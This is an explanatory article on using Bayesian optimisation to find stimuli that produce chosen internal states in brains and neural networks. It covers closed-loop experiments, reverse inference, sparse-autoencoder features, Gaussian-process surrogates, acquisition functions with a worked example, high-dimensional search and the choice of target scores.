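# Searching for inputs that produce a chosen internal state: Bayesian optimisation of stimuli in brains and in neural networks

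## The problem: finding the input that produces a chosen internal state

Stimulus optimisation is the search for an input that produces a chosen internal state in a brain or an artificial neural network. It reverses the usual order of an experiment. A neuroscientist who studies faces would normally show pictures of faces to a volunteer in a scanner and look for the regions that respond. In the reversed experiment, the neuroscientist first chooses a response, such as high activity in one region and low activity in another, and then looks for a picture, sound or task that produces it. Lorenz, Monti and colleagues (2016) proposed running experiments this way in *The Automatic Neuroscientist*, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The target state consists of the response the search tries to produce and the score for how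 close a measured response comes to it.

In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel searched for the preferred stimuli of cells in a cat's visual cortex. They showed the cat images while recording from the cells, and found one that fired strongly for a bar of light at particular positions and angles. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) start from this experiment in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* and ask what stimuli the neurons in artificial networks prefer.

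### The closed loop

A closed loop is an experiment in which each measured response helps decide the next stimulus. The computer presents a stimulus, measures the response and scores how close it is to the target. It then uses the scores so far to choose another stimulus, and repeats the cycle until the score is good enough or time runs out. Gollisch and Herz (2012), in *The iso-response method*, describe a small version for single neurons. The stimulus has two components, such as two tones, whose strengths can be varied. Software detects the neuron's spikes (brief electrical pulses), compares them with a criterion such as a chosen number of spikes, and adjusts the two strengths to try to bring the next response closer to that criterion.

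In a conventional design, the experimenter fixes the list of stimuli before the first measurement. This works well for short lists. Draelos, Loring and colleagues (2025), in *A software platform for real-time and adaptive neuroscience experiments*, calculate how long experiments take in larval zebrafish, whose neurons a microscope can image one plane at a time while the fish watches moving stripes. Testing eight directions of motion, at 20 seconds per stimulus and three repetitions, takes eight minutes per plane. Testing 24 directions, varied separately for each eye, would require 576 combinations and take close to ten hours per plane, or more than 200 hours for the whole brain.

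Adding parameters increases the number of possible stimuli faster than adding finer steps does. DiMattina and Zhang (2013) point out in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of stimulus parameters. With ten levels per parameter, two parameters give 100 stimuli and six give a million. In a space as large as that of three-dimensional shapes, most stimuli would have no effect on the neuron.

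A closed loop concentrates its measurements where earlier responses look promising. The analysis has to finish before the next stimulus, whereas with a fixed list it could wait for weeks. Coverage is also uneven, because the loop seldom returns to stimuli that scored badly. Someone who wants to know about the whole space, including weak responses, may still prefer a fixed list if it is short enough to finish.

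### The problem in symbols

Write x for the stimulus or input, X for the set of inputs that the experimenter allows, and h(x) for the internal response to x. The response may be one number, such as a firing rate, or a long list, such as the activity at thousands of points in the brain. The score s turns it into a single number that grows as the response approaches the target. The task is to find

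x⋆ = arg max s(h(x)), over all x in X,

where "arg max" means the input at which the score is highest. If the target is high activity in region A and low activity in region B, s can simply be the activity of A minus the activity of B. If the target is a fixed level c, as in the experiments of Gollisch and Herz, s can be −|h(x) − c|, which reaches its maximum of zero when the response equals c.

The response surface is the score as a function of the input over all of X. With two stimulus parameters, one can picture it as a landscape whose height is the score. The landscape can be a single hill, and DiMattina and Zhang draw two other possibilities. A neuron that responds to only one of the parameters has a ridge, along which all stimuli are equally good. The surface can also be a saddle, where the same stimulus is a maximum along one parameter and a minimum along the other. Without prior knowledge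 of the neuron, an experimenter cannot prove that the best stimulus found is the best in X.

The choice of X matters because many sensory neurons fire faster as contrast rises, so an unrestricted search may do little more than increase the contrast. Experimenters can prevent this by holding the stimulus's total energy constant.

Writing h(x) also assumes that the same x always gives the same response. But neurons adapt and volunteers get bored, and DiMattina and Zhang explicitly set such effects of history aside. Nobody can write down h for a brain, and the experimenter observes only s(h(x)) plus noise for the stimuli already tried. In an artificial network, h is a known program that anyone with access can rerun on the same input.

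### Why neuroscientists wanted the reversal

Most brain regions take part in many tasks. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025), a primer on measuring brain activity with light, gives the example of the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe. Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate it, but learning, surprise and attention activate it too, so an active amygdala does not mean that a person is looking at something frightening. Inferring a mental process from an active region is called reverse inference.

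Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), set out what is wrong with it and how much of it one can save. As deduction it fails: "if process P occurs, region R is active" and "R is active" do not together yield "P occurs", unless R is active only when P occurs. As evidence it can still count for something. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that P occurred, once R is known to be active, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio

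probability that R is active given P ÷ probability that R is active without P.

This ratio, the Bayes factor, measures how selective the region is. Poldrack estimated it for Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language, from a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that concerned language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5%), which gives a ratio of about 2.3. Seeing the area active should therefore raise a person's estimate of the probability that a task engages language from 0.5 to 0.69, or from 0.2 to only about 0.36.

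That is weak evidence by the usual convention, which counts any Bayes factor below 3 as weak, even though this is the most famous language area in the brain. The estimate depends on the database's coarse categories and on the size of the region. A cube 4 millimetres wide gave a Bayes factor of 4.5, and one 40 millimetres wide gave 1.7. Reverse inference therefore has some value, and *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023), an fMRI study that relies on it, reasonably calls wholesale rejection too pessimistic. But its strength depends on the denominator of the ratio, and working that out requires knowing how the region responds to everything else.

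A study that tests one or two tasks cannot supply this. Lorenz and colleagues describe the confusion that results: researchers studying pain named one set of regions the "pain matrix", while others studying surprising stimuli named a very similar set the "salience network". Pooling published studies helps somewhat, but the studies differ in scanners, analysis and volunteers, and their group averages hide differences between people. A closed loop can instead search many tasks for those that drive one region in one person. Finding the single best task is not enough to judge selectivity, though, because a quite different task may drive the region almost as well. The search must also map more of the response surface to detect such tasks.

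### What there is to search for inside a network

Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, face a similar problem. An artificial neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives from earlier units by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while researchers study the network. An image network takes pixel values as input. A language model takes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a list of activations for every token at each layer.

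A list of d activations is a point in a d-dimensional space, called the activation space. A direction in that space is a pattern across the units, such as one unit strongly up and another slightly down. To measure how far an activation list h lies along a direction v, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products: v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d. If v has a one in one place and zeros everywhere else, this sum is the activation of a single unit.

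Early interpretability work looked mostly at single units, much as neuroscience had begun with single selective neurons. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) follow this parallel in detail in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. But one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) review a leading explanation, superposition, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. In superposition, the network represents more features than it has dimensions, each as its own direction. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles, so a third has to overlap with them, and activity along one then registers faintly along the others. The overlap does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

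The sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. An encoder turns the activation list h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = f(Wh + a)  and  ĥ = Dz + b.

Here W and D are tables of weights, a and b are constant offsets, and f is a simple function that can set entries to zero. Each column of D is a feature's direction in activation space, and the matching entry of z is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the weights to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z) small on average. The first term is the reconstruction error, Ω is a penalty that grows as more of z becomes active, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026)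 stress that a low value shows good reconstruction from few features, not that the network itself uses those features. Replacing activations with their reconstructions can also make a model much worse at predicting text. When researchers did this in OpenAI's GPT-4, using 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

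### Why a feature needs its inputs

That training formula doesn't refer to meaning, so it produces a numbered list of directions without labels. To label a feature, someone has to find out what activates it or what it does to the output, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing both. To find out what activates a feature, researchers most often run a large collection of texts or images through the network and look at the examples on which the feature is most active. With millions of features, they cannot do this by hand, so they have a language model propose the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats the warning that such labels are only hypotheses.

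Interpreting the coffee feature in that title is another case of reverse inference. Someone who sees a feature labelled "coffee" become active needs to know how often it is active on other inputs before concluding that the network is processing something about coffee. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as better supported if it predicts the feature's activity on new examples, especially near misses where the feature should be inactive.

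A collection of examples can also lack the informative ones. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that photograph alone whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. Photographs of a bird without a branch or a branch without a bird would help, but the collection may have neither. This is a reason to search the space of possible inputs, including inputs that nobody has collected. Researchers call the search activation maximisation when its aim is the strongest possible response.

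Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a possible alternative to search, which trains one copy of a language model to put an activation list into words and a second copy to rebuild the list from those words. The text is much easier to read than a table of features. But it can be false, since it sometimes includes details that were not in the model's input, and generating it takes hundreds of tokens for every activation list. By contrast, anyone can test an input found by search by running it through the network and seeing whether the feature responds. Even a correct account of what activates a feature doesn't show what the network does with that feature. Finding that out requires changing the feature and measuring the effects downstream.

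### Search with and without gradients

The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope tells how much the score would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed put. If the slope for one pixel is 3, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. A gradient-based search starts from some input, computes all the slopes and takes a small step uphill:

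new x = old x + ε × gradient,

where ε sets the size of the step. Then it computes the slopes again at the new point. Because every operation in a network is known, backpropagation (a calculation that works backwards from the score to the input) delivers all the slopes in one pass. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

This saves many measurements. One network that Nguyen and colleagues use takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, each containing 154,587 numbers. Finding the slopes by slightly changing one number at a time would take that many extra measurements for a single step.

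Gradient-free search uses only the scores of inputs already tried, so it works on a system whose equations nobody knows. An evolutionary search keeps a population of stimuli, discards most of the poor ones, and recombines and randomly alters the survivors. Other methods use measurements to estimate which direction of change raises the score. One that DiMattina and Zhang describe changes the stimulus at random, correlates the changes with the neuron's firing rate, and shifts the stimulus in the direction estimated to raise that rate. Unlike a gradient computed from known equations, these estimates are noisy, and each one takes recording time.

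The gradient describes how the score changes only near the current input, so a search that follows it can stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one elsewhere. It also gives no direction where the score is flat, and a sparse feature that is exactly zero on most inputs is flat over much of the input space. Text adds another difficulty because tokens are discrete, so the search cannot move from one to another in small steps. A living brain has no program to differentiate, so the search must rely on a few dozen noisy scores. Bayesian optimisation needs no gradient and is designed for this situation.

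## How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next stimulus

Bayesian optimisation is one way of choosing the next stimulus in a closed loop. After each measurement, the computer refits a surrogate, a statistical model of the response surface that is quick to compute, to all the scores so far. It uses the surrogate to compute an acquisition function, which estimates how useful it would be to measure each stimulus in X next. It then presents the stimulus with the highest value. Only the presentation takes up the volunteer's time, so the computer can evaluate thousands of stimuli without presenting them.

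### The Gaussian process

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite list of inputs jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Before the first measurement, it spreads probability over a wide range of response surfaces. Each measurement lowers the probability of surfaces that pass far from the measured score. The surfaces that remain probable agree closely near the stimuli already tried and differ elsewhere. Together they give a predicted score and a standard deviation for every untested stimulus.

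A mean function and a kernel define the process. Experimenters usually subtract the average from the scores and set the mean function to zero, which leaves the kernel to do the work. The kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the scores at two stimuli, and it expresses the assumption that similar stimuli produce similar responses. The squared-exponential kernel, which Lorenz and colleagues used in their fMRI experiment, is

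k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−d² / (2ℓ²)).

Here d is the distance between the two stimuli, and σ_f² is the variance of the score before any measurement. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the correlation between two stimuli's scores falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 for stimuli one length scale apart, 0.14 at two length scales and 0.01 at three.

This kernel assumes a very smooth response surface. The Matérn family allows rougher ones, and its most common member is

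k(x, x′) = σ_f² (1 + √5 d/ℓ + 5d²/(3ℓ²)) exp(−√5 d/ℓ).

With a length scale of 2, two stimuli at distance 1 have a correlation of 0.83 under this kernel and 0.88 under the squared exponential. At distance 6, the correlation is higher under this kernel, at 0.028 compared with 0.011. When stimuli have several parameters, each can have its own length scale, and the sum of (x_i − x_i′)²/ℓ_i² over the parameters replaces d²/ℓ². A parameter with a very long length scale hardly affects the prediction.

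A measured score y is the true score plus noise with variance σ_n². Frazier's *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) notes that almost all work in the field assumes this noise is Gaussian, independent between measurements and constant in variance. This assumption fails when neurons adapt or volunteers get bored.

Suppose the experimenter has tried n stimuli. Let y be the list of their scores, K the n × n table of kernel values between every pair of them, and k(x) the list of kernel values between each of them and a new stimulus x. Conditioning the Gaussian distribution on the measured scores gives

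m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x),

where I is the identity matrix, m(x) is the predicted score (the posterior mean) and σ²(x) its variance. The formulas are easiest to read for a single measurement y₁ at x₁ with σ_f² = 1. The prediction is then k(x, x₁) y₁ / (1 + σ_n²), a slightly shrunken copy of the measured score that fades with distance. The variance is 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + σ_n²), which is small near x₁ and returns to 1 far away. The scores do not appear in the variance formula at all. Once the kernel and noise are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on which stimuli the experimenter has tried.

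### Acquisition functions

A useful rule for choosing the next stimulus has to combine exploitation (measuring where the prediction is good) with exploration (measuring where little is known). Presenting the stimulus with the highest prediction each time can fail, as Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998) show in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions* with a curve whose lowest point they wanted to find from five evaluations. The surrogate's lowest prediction lay almost exactly at a local minimum, so following the predictions alone would have located that minimum ever more precisely and missed the lower one. Always measuring where the uncertainty is greatest is no better, because it ignores the scores so far.

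Expected improvement does this by asking how much a measurement would raise the best score on average. Let F be the unknown score at x, which the surrogate describes as Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ. The improvement is F − best if F exceeds the best score so far, and zero otherwise. To average it, we write F as m + σu, where u is a standard Gaussian variable, and integrate over the values of u for which F exceeds the best score. The integral splits into two terms:

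EI = (m − best) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (m − best)/σ.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and here it equals the probability that F beats the best score. φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

Expected improvement grows with both m and σ. Jones and colleagues derive the rates, which are Φ(z) per unit of m and φ(z) per unit of σ when the search is for the highest score. At z = 0, where the prediction equals the best score, a small increase in σ adds 0.8 times as much as the same increase in m. At z = −2, it adds 2.4 times as much. A stimulus with a poor prediction can therefore still be chosen, but only if the prediction is very uncertain. On their curve, this rule first chose the local minimum at x = 2.8. Expected improvement there fell sharply after the evaluation, and the rule next chose x = 8.8, in the region that following the predictions alone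 would never have reached.

The upper confidence bound is simpler:

UCB = m + κσ.

The experimenter chooses κ, the weight given to uncertainty, which is the same for every stimulus. With κ = 0 the search only exploits, and with a very large κ it measures wherever σ is largest. The basic form of expected improvement has no such setting, but many programs add a margin ξ by which a new score must beat the best one to count as an improvement. A larger ξ produces more exploration.

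### A worked example

Let x be one property of a stimulus, such as the loudness of a tone, on a scale from 0 to 10. The kernel is exp(−d²/8), a squared exponential with σ_f² = 1 and ℓ = 2, and the noise variance is 0.1. The experimenter has measured scores of 0.5 at x = 2 and 1.0 at x = 8, so the best score so far is 1.0.

The matrix K + σ_n² I has 1.1 on its diagonal and exp(−36/8) = 0.011 elsewhere. Multiplying its inverse by the two scores gives the weights 0.445 and 0.905. The point x = 5 lies three units from both measurements, so both kernel values are exp(−9/8) = 0.325. The prediction is 0.325 × (0.445 + 0.905) = 0.44, and the variance formula gives a standard deviation of 0.90. At x = 7 the kernel values are 0.044 and 0.882, which give a prediction of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.54.

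The expected improvements are

x = 5: (0.44 − 1) × 0.266 + 0.90 × 0.328 = 0.146

x = 7: (0.82 − 1) × 0.368 + 0.54 × 0.377 = 0.136.

The computer therefore presents the tone at x = 5 rather than the one at x = 7, although its predicted score is little more than half as high. The tone at x = 7 is more likely to beat 1.0 (37% against 27%), but its average margin when it does is 0.37, compared with 0.55 for x = 5.

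| Stimulus | m | σ | Chance of beating 1.0 | EI | UCB, κ = 1 | UCB, κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 27% | 0.146 | 1.34 | 2.24 |
| x = 6 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 31% | 0.163 | 1.42 | 2.22 |
| x = 7 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 37% | 0.136 | 1.36 | 1.90 |
| x = 8 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.080 | 1.21 | 1.51 |

Across all points, expected improvement is highest near x = 6, between the two candidates. The upper confidence bound is higher at x = 7 than at x = 5 when κ is 1, and lower when κ is 2. The order changes at a κ of about 1.05.

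Now suppose the experimenter presents x = 5 and measures 0.4. The expected improvement at x = 7 drops from 0.136 to 0.083, partly because the new measurement reduced the uncertainty there. The expected improvement is now highest, at about 0.146, near the right-hand end of the range, where nobody has measured yet, so the search goes there next. Such searches often visit the edges of X early, because a point at the edge has measured neighbours on only one side.

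In the row for x = 8, the experimenter measured 1.0, but the surrogate predicts 0.91 because measurements are noisy and part of a high score is probably luck. Some uncertainty remains, so presenting the same tone again has some value. Noise also makes "best" ambiguous. Lorenz and colleagues used the highest observed score, whereas *Neuroadaptive Bayesian Optimization*, a set of workshop slides (Lorenz, 2017), uses the highest predicted score. With the predicted value of 0.91 as the best, x = 7 moves narrowly ahead of x = 5 (0.1724 against 0.1716). A lucky early score makes more difference under the observed definition, because later scores may never match it.

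### Origins in computer experiments

Expected improvement came from engineering and mathematics. Jonas Mockus and others proposed it in the 1970s, and Jones and colleagues later built a complete algorithm around it for industrial computer simulations, such as a car crash simulation that could take twenty hours to run. Unlike a noisy living system, such a simulation returns exactly the same output each time it receives the same input. With no measurement noise, σ_n² is zero, so the surrogate passes through every evaluated point and the expected improvement at those points is exactly zero.

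They also explain why a Gaussian process suits a noise-free program. Ordinary regression fits a simple curve and treats the remaining errors as independent and random. In a deterministic program, the errors come from terms missing from the curve, and those terms take similar values at neighbouring inputs. If the curve is too low at one point, it is probably too low nearby as well, and the Gaussian process's kernel captures that regularity.

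Harold Kushner's 1964 paper, which Jones and colleagues credit with starting the field, was about finding a maximum in the presence of noise, and geologists used similar models to map ore from noisy core samples. But Jones and colleagues wrote that the extension of their own algorithm to noisy functions was "not immediately clear", because improvement should be measured in the underlying signal, which can't be observed directly. The term σ_n² accounts for noise in the surrogate. Brain experiments are noisy, but a surrogate would be worth using even if they weren't, because each evaluation takes substantial resources.

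### Similarity and hyperparameters

The method depends on the kernel, which is calculated from the distance between stimuli. This distance is obvious for loudness or contrast, but for a set of different tasks or pictures, the experimenter has to arrange them in a space where neighbours produce similar responses. If the arrangement is wrong, a high score at one stimulus raises the predictions for unrelated stimuli, and the search wastes measurements on them.

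The length scale, the signal variance and the noise variance are the surrogate's hyperparameters. If the length scale in the example were 0.5, the two measurements would no longer affect the prediction at x = 5, and the expected improvement there would fall to 0.083, the same as at any other point far from the data. Expected improvement would be highest within half a unit of x = 8, so the search would stay close to its best stimulus. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, prove a general version of this. When the measured points are almost uncorrelated under the kernel, expected improvement is highest at a point that still correlates substantially with the current best. With short length scales, that point has to be near the current best, so the search becomes local instead of global.

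The standard way to choose the hyperparameters is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability of the measured scores under the surrogate. Its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y − ½ log |K + σ_n² I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term rewards a good fit to the scores. The second, which contains the determinant of the matrix, penalises surrogates flexible enough to fit almost anything. An experimenter can do this calculation before the experiment with earlier data, as Lorenz and colleagues did, or repeat it during the run as scores arrive. Values fixed beforehand are stable but may not suit a new volunteer. Repeating the calculation during the run adapts the values to the volunteer, but length scales are hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, estimated length scales for simulated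 functions whose true values they knew. In 50 dimensions the estimates scattered widely when data were scarce. Adding a prior for the length scale reduced the scatter, but the estimates then stayed near the centre of the prior, even after 1,000 observations.

Jones and colleagues recommend testing the surrogate before relying on it. They leave out one observation at a time, predict it from the others, and check whether the true value lies within three standard errors of the prediction. On one test function with 21 evaluations, the surrogate failed this check until they replaced the function's values with their logarithms. The predictions were still not very accurate, but the standard errors correctly reflected how inaccurate they were. Correct standard errors matter more than accurate predictions for choosing the next stimulus, since the acquisition function uses σ as well as m. However,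 the check has little power to detect a bad surrogate in a short brain experiment, which yields only a dozen or so scores.

### When to stop

Expected improvement also suggests when to stop, namely when even the most useful measurement would gain very little. Jones and colleagues stopped once the highest expected improvement fell below 1% of the best value. They tried this on four standard test functions:

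| Test function | Variables | Evaluations when the rule was met | Actual error at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 28 | 0.2% |
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 32 | 0.1% |
| Hartman 3 | 3 | 34 | 1.7% |
| Hartman 6 | 6 | 84 | 1.9% |

On the last function, reaching an error below 1% would have taken 121 evaluations. The rule stops too early for two reasons. The formula for σ treats the estimated hyperparameters as exact, which makes the uncertainty too small. Expected improvement also counts the gain from only one more evaluation, although the searcher could make many. Requiring the 1% level twice in a row before stopping reduced the errors on the two Hartman functions to 0.5% and 0.6%.

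Noise makes this rule impractical. When a stimulus's predicted score equals the best score, its expected improvement is about 0.4σ. In the worked example, 1% of the best score is 0.01, so σ at that stimulus would have to fall below 0.025. With a noise variance of 0.1, reaching that level would take about 160 presentations of the same tone.

Brain experiments therefore use cruder stopping rules. Lorenz and colleagues stopped every run after 19 observations. In *Real-time monitoring of infant theta power during naturalistic social experiences*, Throm, Gui and colleagues (2023) stopped when the algorithm chose the same stimulus three times in a row, or after 15 presentations. They used expected improvement with a margin ξ to choose from a grid of 16 combinations of an actor's gaze and voice. With ξ = 0.1, the algorithm chose the same stimulus three times in a row for 11 of the 12 infants who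 completed the session, after nine presentations on average. With ξ = 1, it did so for only 1 of 25.

Throm and colleagues take convergence in the first group as a sign that the measured responses were reliable, but the contrast between the groups weakens that interpretation. A small ξ makes the algorithm return to the stimulus it currently rates best, so three identical choices may come from the setting rather than from a clear peak in the infant's responses. Repeating the whole search with the same infant and comparing the results would be a better test of reliability. Stopping after a fixed number of observations avoids this problem but doesn't adapt to volunteers who need more measurements than others.

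### How many dimensions the search can handle

According to Papenmeier and colleagues, researchers long believed that Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process works only up to about 20 dimensions. The reason is that stimuli tend to lie farther apart as the number of dimensions, D, grows. Two stimuli drawn at random from a cube with sides of length 1 have an average squared distance of D/6. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 0.5, two stimuli at that distance have a correlation of exp(−D/3), which is 0.51 in two dimensions, 0.14 in six and 0.0003 in 24. Almost every stimulus is then too far from every measurement for the surrogate to predict anything about it. Hvarfner and colleagues calculated that, with this length scale in 24 dimensions, even 5,000 evenly spread measurements would be practically independent of one another.

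Their remedy is to let the length scale grow in proportion to √D. They keep the ordinary algorithm and give each length scale a log-normal prior,

ℓ_i ~ LogNormal(√2 + ½ log D, √3),

whose most probable value is about 0.5 in six dimensions and rises as √D from there. The typical correlation between two random stimuli then no longer shrinks as dimensions are added. This amounts to assuming that a surface with many parameters is smoother along each of them. Hvarfner and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as designing a car with 124 parameters and controlling a simulated humanoid robot with 6,392. It clearly beat the specialised high-dimensional methods on the humanoid and on a 180-dimensional task with DNA data, and came first or second on the other three real-world tasks.

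Later work has confirmed the result on these tasks. In *BO-Arena*, Doumont, Christie and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the leading methods and ran them on six problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, in most cases for 1,000 rounds and 20 repetitions each. They conclude that there is no convincing evidence that more complex surrogates beat a well-implemented Gaussian process on continuous problems like these. Several papers that reported such an advantage had compared their methods with weak or faulty versions of the Gaussian process.

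It is less clear why this works. Hvarfner and colleagues attribute the success to a surrogate that is simple enough to learn about the whole space. Papenmeier and colleagues found a cause of the earlier failures in how programs fit length scales. Programs follow the gradient of the marginal likelihood, but in high dimensions a short starting value makes that gradient practically zero, so the length scale never moves. Starting from √D/10 instead gave competitive results without any special prior. They attribute good performance on problems with around 1,000 dimensions to local search around the best points, not to an accurate surrogate.

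Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) report a result that points the same way in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. They replaced the usual kernel with a linear one, which can represent only a tilted plane. A plane has its highest point at the edge of the space, so the unmodified version kept choosing stimuli at the boundary and performed badly. After they mapped the inputs onto a sphere, which has no boundary, the linear surrogate matched the best methods on problems with 60 to more than 6,000 dimensions. A plane can't describe a complicated surface as a whole, but with about as many measurements as dimensions, there is barely enough data to fit even a plane. They call true global optimisation all but impossible in that situation.

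The studies partly disagree about local search. Papenmeier and colleagues recommend drawing some candidate stimuli close to the best ones, because the acquisition function is flat over much of a large space. In the newer benchmark, turning off this local sampling made no difference to the method of Hvarfner and colleagues. That method maximises the logarithm of expected improvement, which keeps a usable slope where expected improvement itself is too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. Local sampling may therefore be unnecessary, but the benchmark does not show that the search finds the global maximum. A search with 1,000 measurements in 6,392 dimensions can find a much better input than the ones it started with and still leave most of the response surface unknown.

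The choice of test problems also limits the evidence. Papenmeier and colleagues point out that two popular problems, the car and DNA tasks, have a simple structure that favours long length scales. In the 2026 benchmark, a different method won by a wide margin on each of three synthetic functions. Surfaces that vary rapidly are hard to model with a single long length scale. In *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), a method that models only a region around the best point gained most on the fastest-varying functions, in 50 and 100 dimensions.

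Bayesian optimisation can also struggle in few dimensions if the surface behaves differently in different regions. *Regime-Adaptive Bayesian Optimization via Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2026) compares the rescaled Gaussian process with a mixture of Gaussian processes on Schwefel's function, which has many valleys. The single process ended 2.6 times as far from the lowest possible value as the mixture did in six dimensions, and 1.8 times as far in ten. A brain region that responds strongly to two unrelated kinds of stimulus could cause a similar problem.

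Giving every parameter its own length scale can also worsen results when data are scarce. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) reports better results in 100 dimensions with a single shared length scale, even on functions whose true length scales differed between dimensions. Estimating 100 length scales from a few hundred scores introduced more error than wrongly assuming they were all equal.

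High-dimensional problems are sometimes easier than they look because only a few parameters matter. In a simulated circuit that Jones and colleagues describe, two of the 36 input variables and their interaction accounted for 66% of the variation in the predicted voltage spike. But the circuit's designers needed 120 runs to fit the surrogate model used for this prediction, and the recent benchmarks allow around 1,000. At the 20 seconds per stimulus that Lorenz and colleagues used, 1,000 measurements would take more than five and a half hours in the scanner. For now, researchers running scanner experiments have to describe their stimuli with a few well-chosen parameters.

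## What counts as the target state, and whether any input can reach it

Bayesian optimisation maximises whatever score the experimenter gives it, so the choice of score can determine which stimulus it finds. Suppose a researcher wants to activate brain region A, is also recording from region B, and has three stimuli. The first evokes an activity of 4 in A and 3 in B, the second evokes 2 and 0.2, and the third evokes 1 and 0. Each stimulus is the best under some reasonable score.

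### Four kinds of target

The simplest target is high activity in one neuron, brain region or network unit, and the score is that activity, s = h_A. In their fMRI experiment, Lorenz and colleagues instead used the contrast between an occipital and a temporal region, s = h_A − h_B.

A template is a whole pattern of activity, t, that the response should resemble. It could be an EEG, a recording of electrical activity from the scalp, made while the volunteer looked at another picture. A common measure of resemblance is the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

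s = (h · t) / (‖h‖ ‖t‖),

where h · t is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + … + h_n²) is the length of the list. The cosine equals 1 when h is a positive multiple of t.

An exact point is the strictest target. Its score, s = −‖h − t‖, reaches its maximum of zero only if every entry of h equals the matching entry of t.

| Target | Score | (4, 3) | (2, 0.2) | (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
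| Activity of A | h_A | **4** | 2 | 1 |
| A minus B | h_A − h_B | 1 | **1.8** | 1 |
| Template (1, 0) | cosine | 0.80 | 0.995 | **1** |
| Exact point (2, 0) | −‖h − t‖ | −3.61 | **−0.20** | −1 |

The stimulus (4, 3) scores highest on activity in A alone, although it drives B almost as strongly. The stimulus (1, 0) scores highest on the cosine even though it barely activates A, because multiplying a response by a constant leaves the angle unchanged. This also makes the cosine sensitive to noise when responses are weak. If a measurement error added 0.5 to B's activity each time, the cosine would fall to 0.89 for (1, 0) and to 0.94 for (2, 0.2), reversing their order. Strength does matter when the target is an exact point, so the targets (1, 0) and (2, 0) are best matched by different stimuli, although they are identical as templates.

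The contrast depends on an implicit choice of units. In the general form h_A − w h_B, (4, 3) scores highest when the weight w is below 0.71, (2, 0.2) when w is between 0.71 and 5, and (1, 0) when w is larger. Signals from two regions can differ in how much they normally vary, so w = 1 needs justification as much as any other weight.

### A score for many neurons at once

An electrode array can record dozens of neurons together, and they usually prefer different stimuli. Cowley, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive stimulus selection for optimizing neural population responses*, recorded from V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. One neuron there responded most to teddy bears and another to arrangements of round fruit. Since no picture was best for every neuron, they scored the response of the whole population, a list r of spike counts, by

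s = ‖r‖ + (1/M) Σⱼ ‖r − rⱼ‖,

where r₁ to r_M are the responses to the M pictures already shown. The first term favours strong responses, and the second favours responses far from the earlier ones. Because of the second term, the same picture can score differently early and late in the session. The search therefore collects a varied set of strong responses instead of homing in on one state.

Their algorithm, Adept, chose from about 10,000 photographs. It predicted a new picture's score by averaging the results for pictures already shown, giving more weight to those that an image-recognition network represented similarly. This resembles a Gaussian process's prediction but provides no standard deviation, so Adept could not favour pictures whose predicted scores were uncertain.

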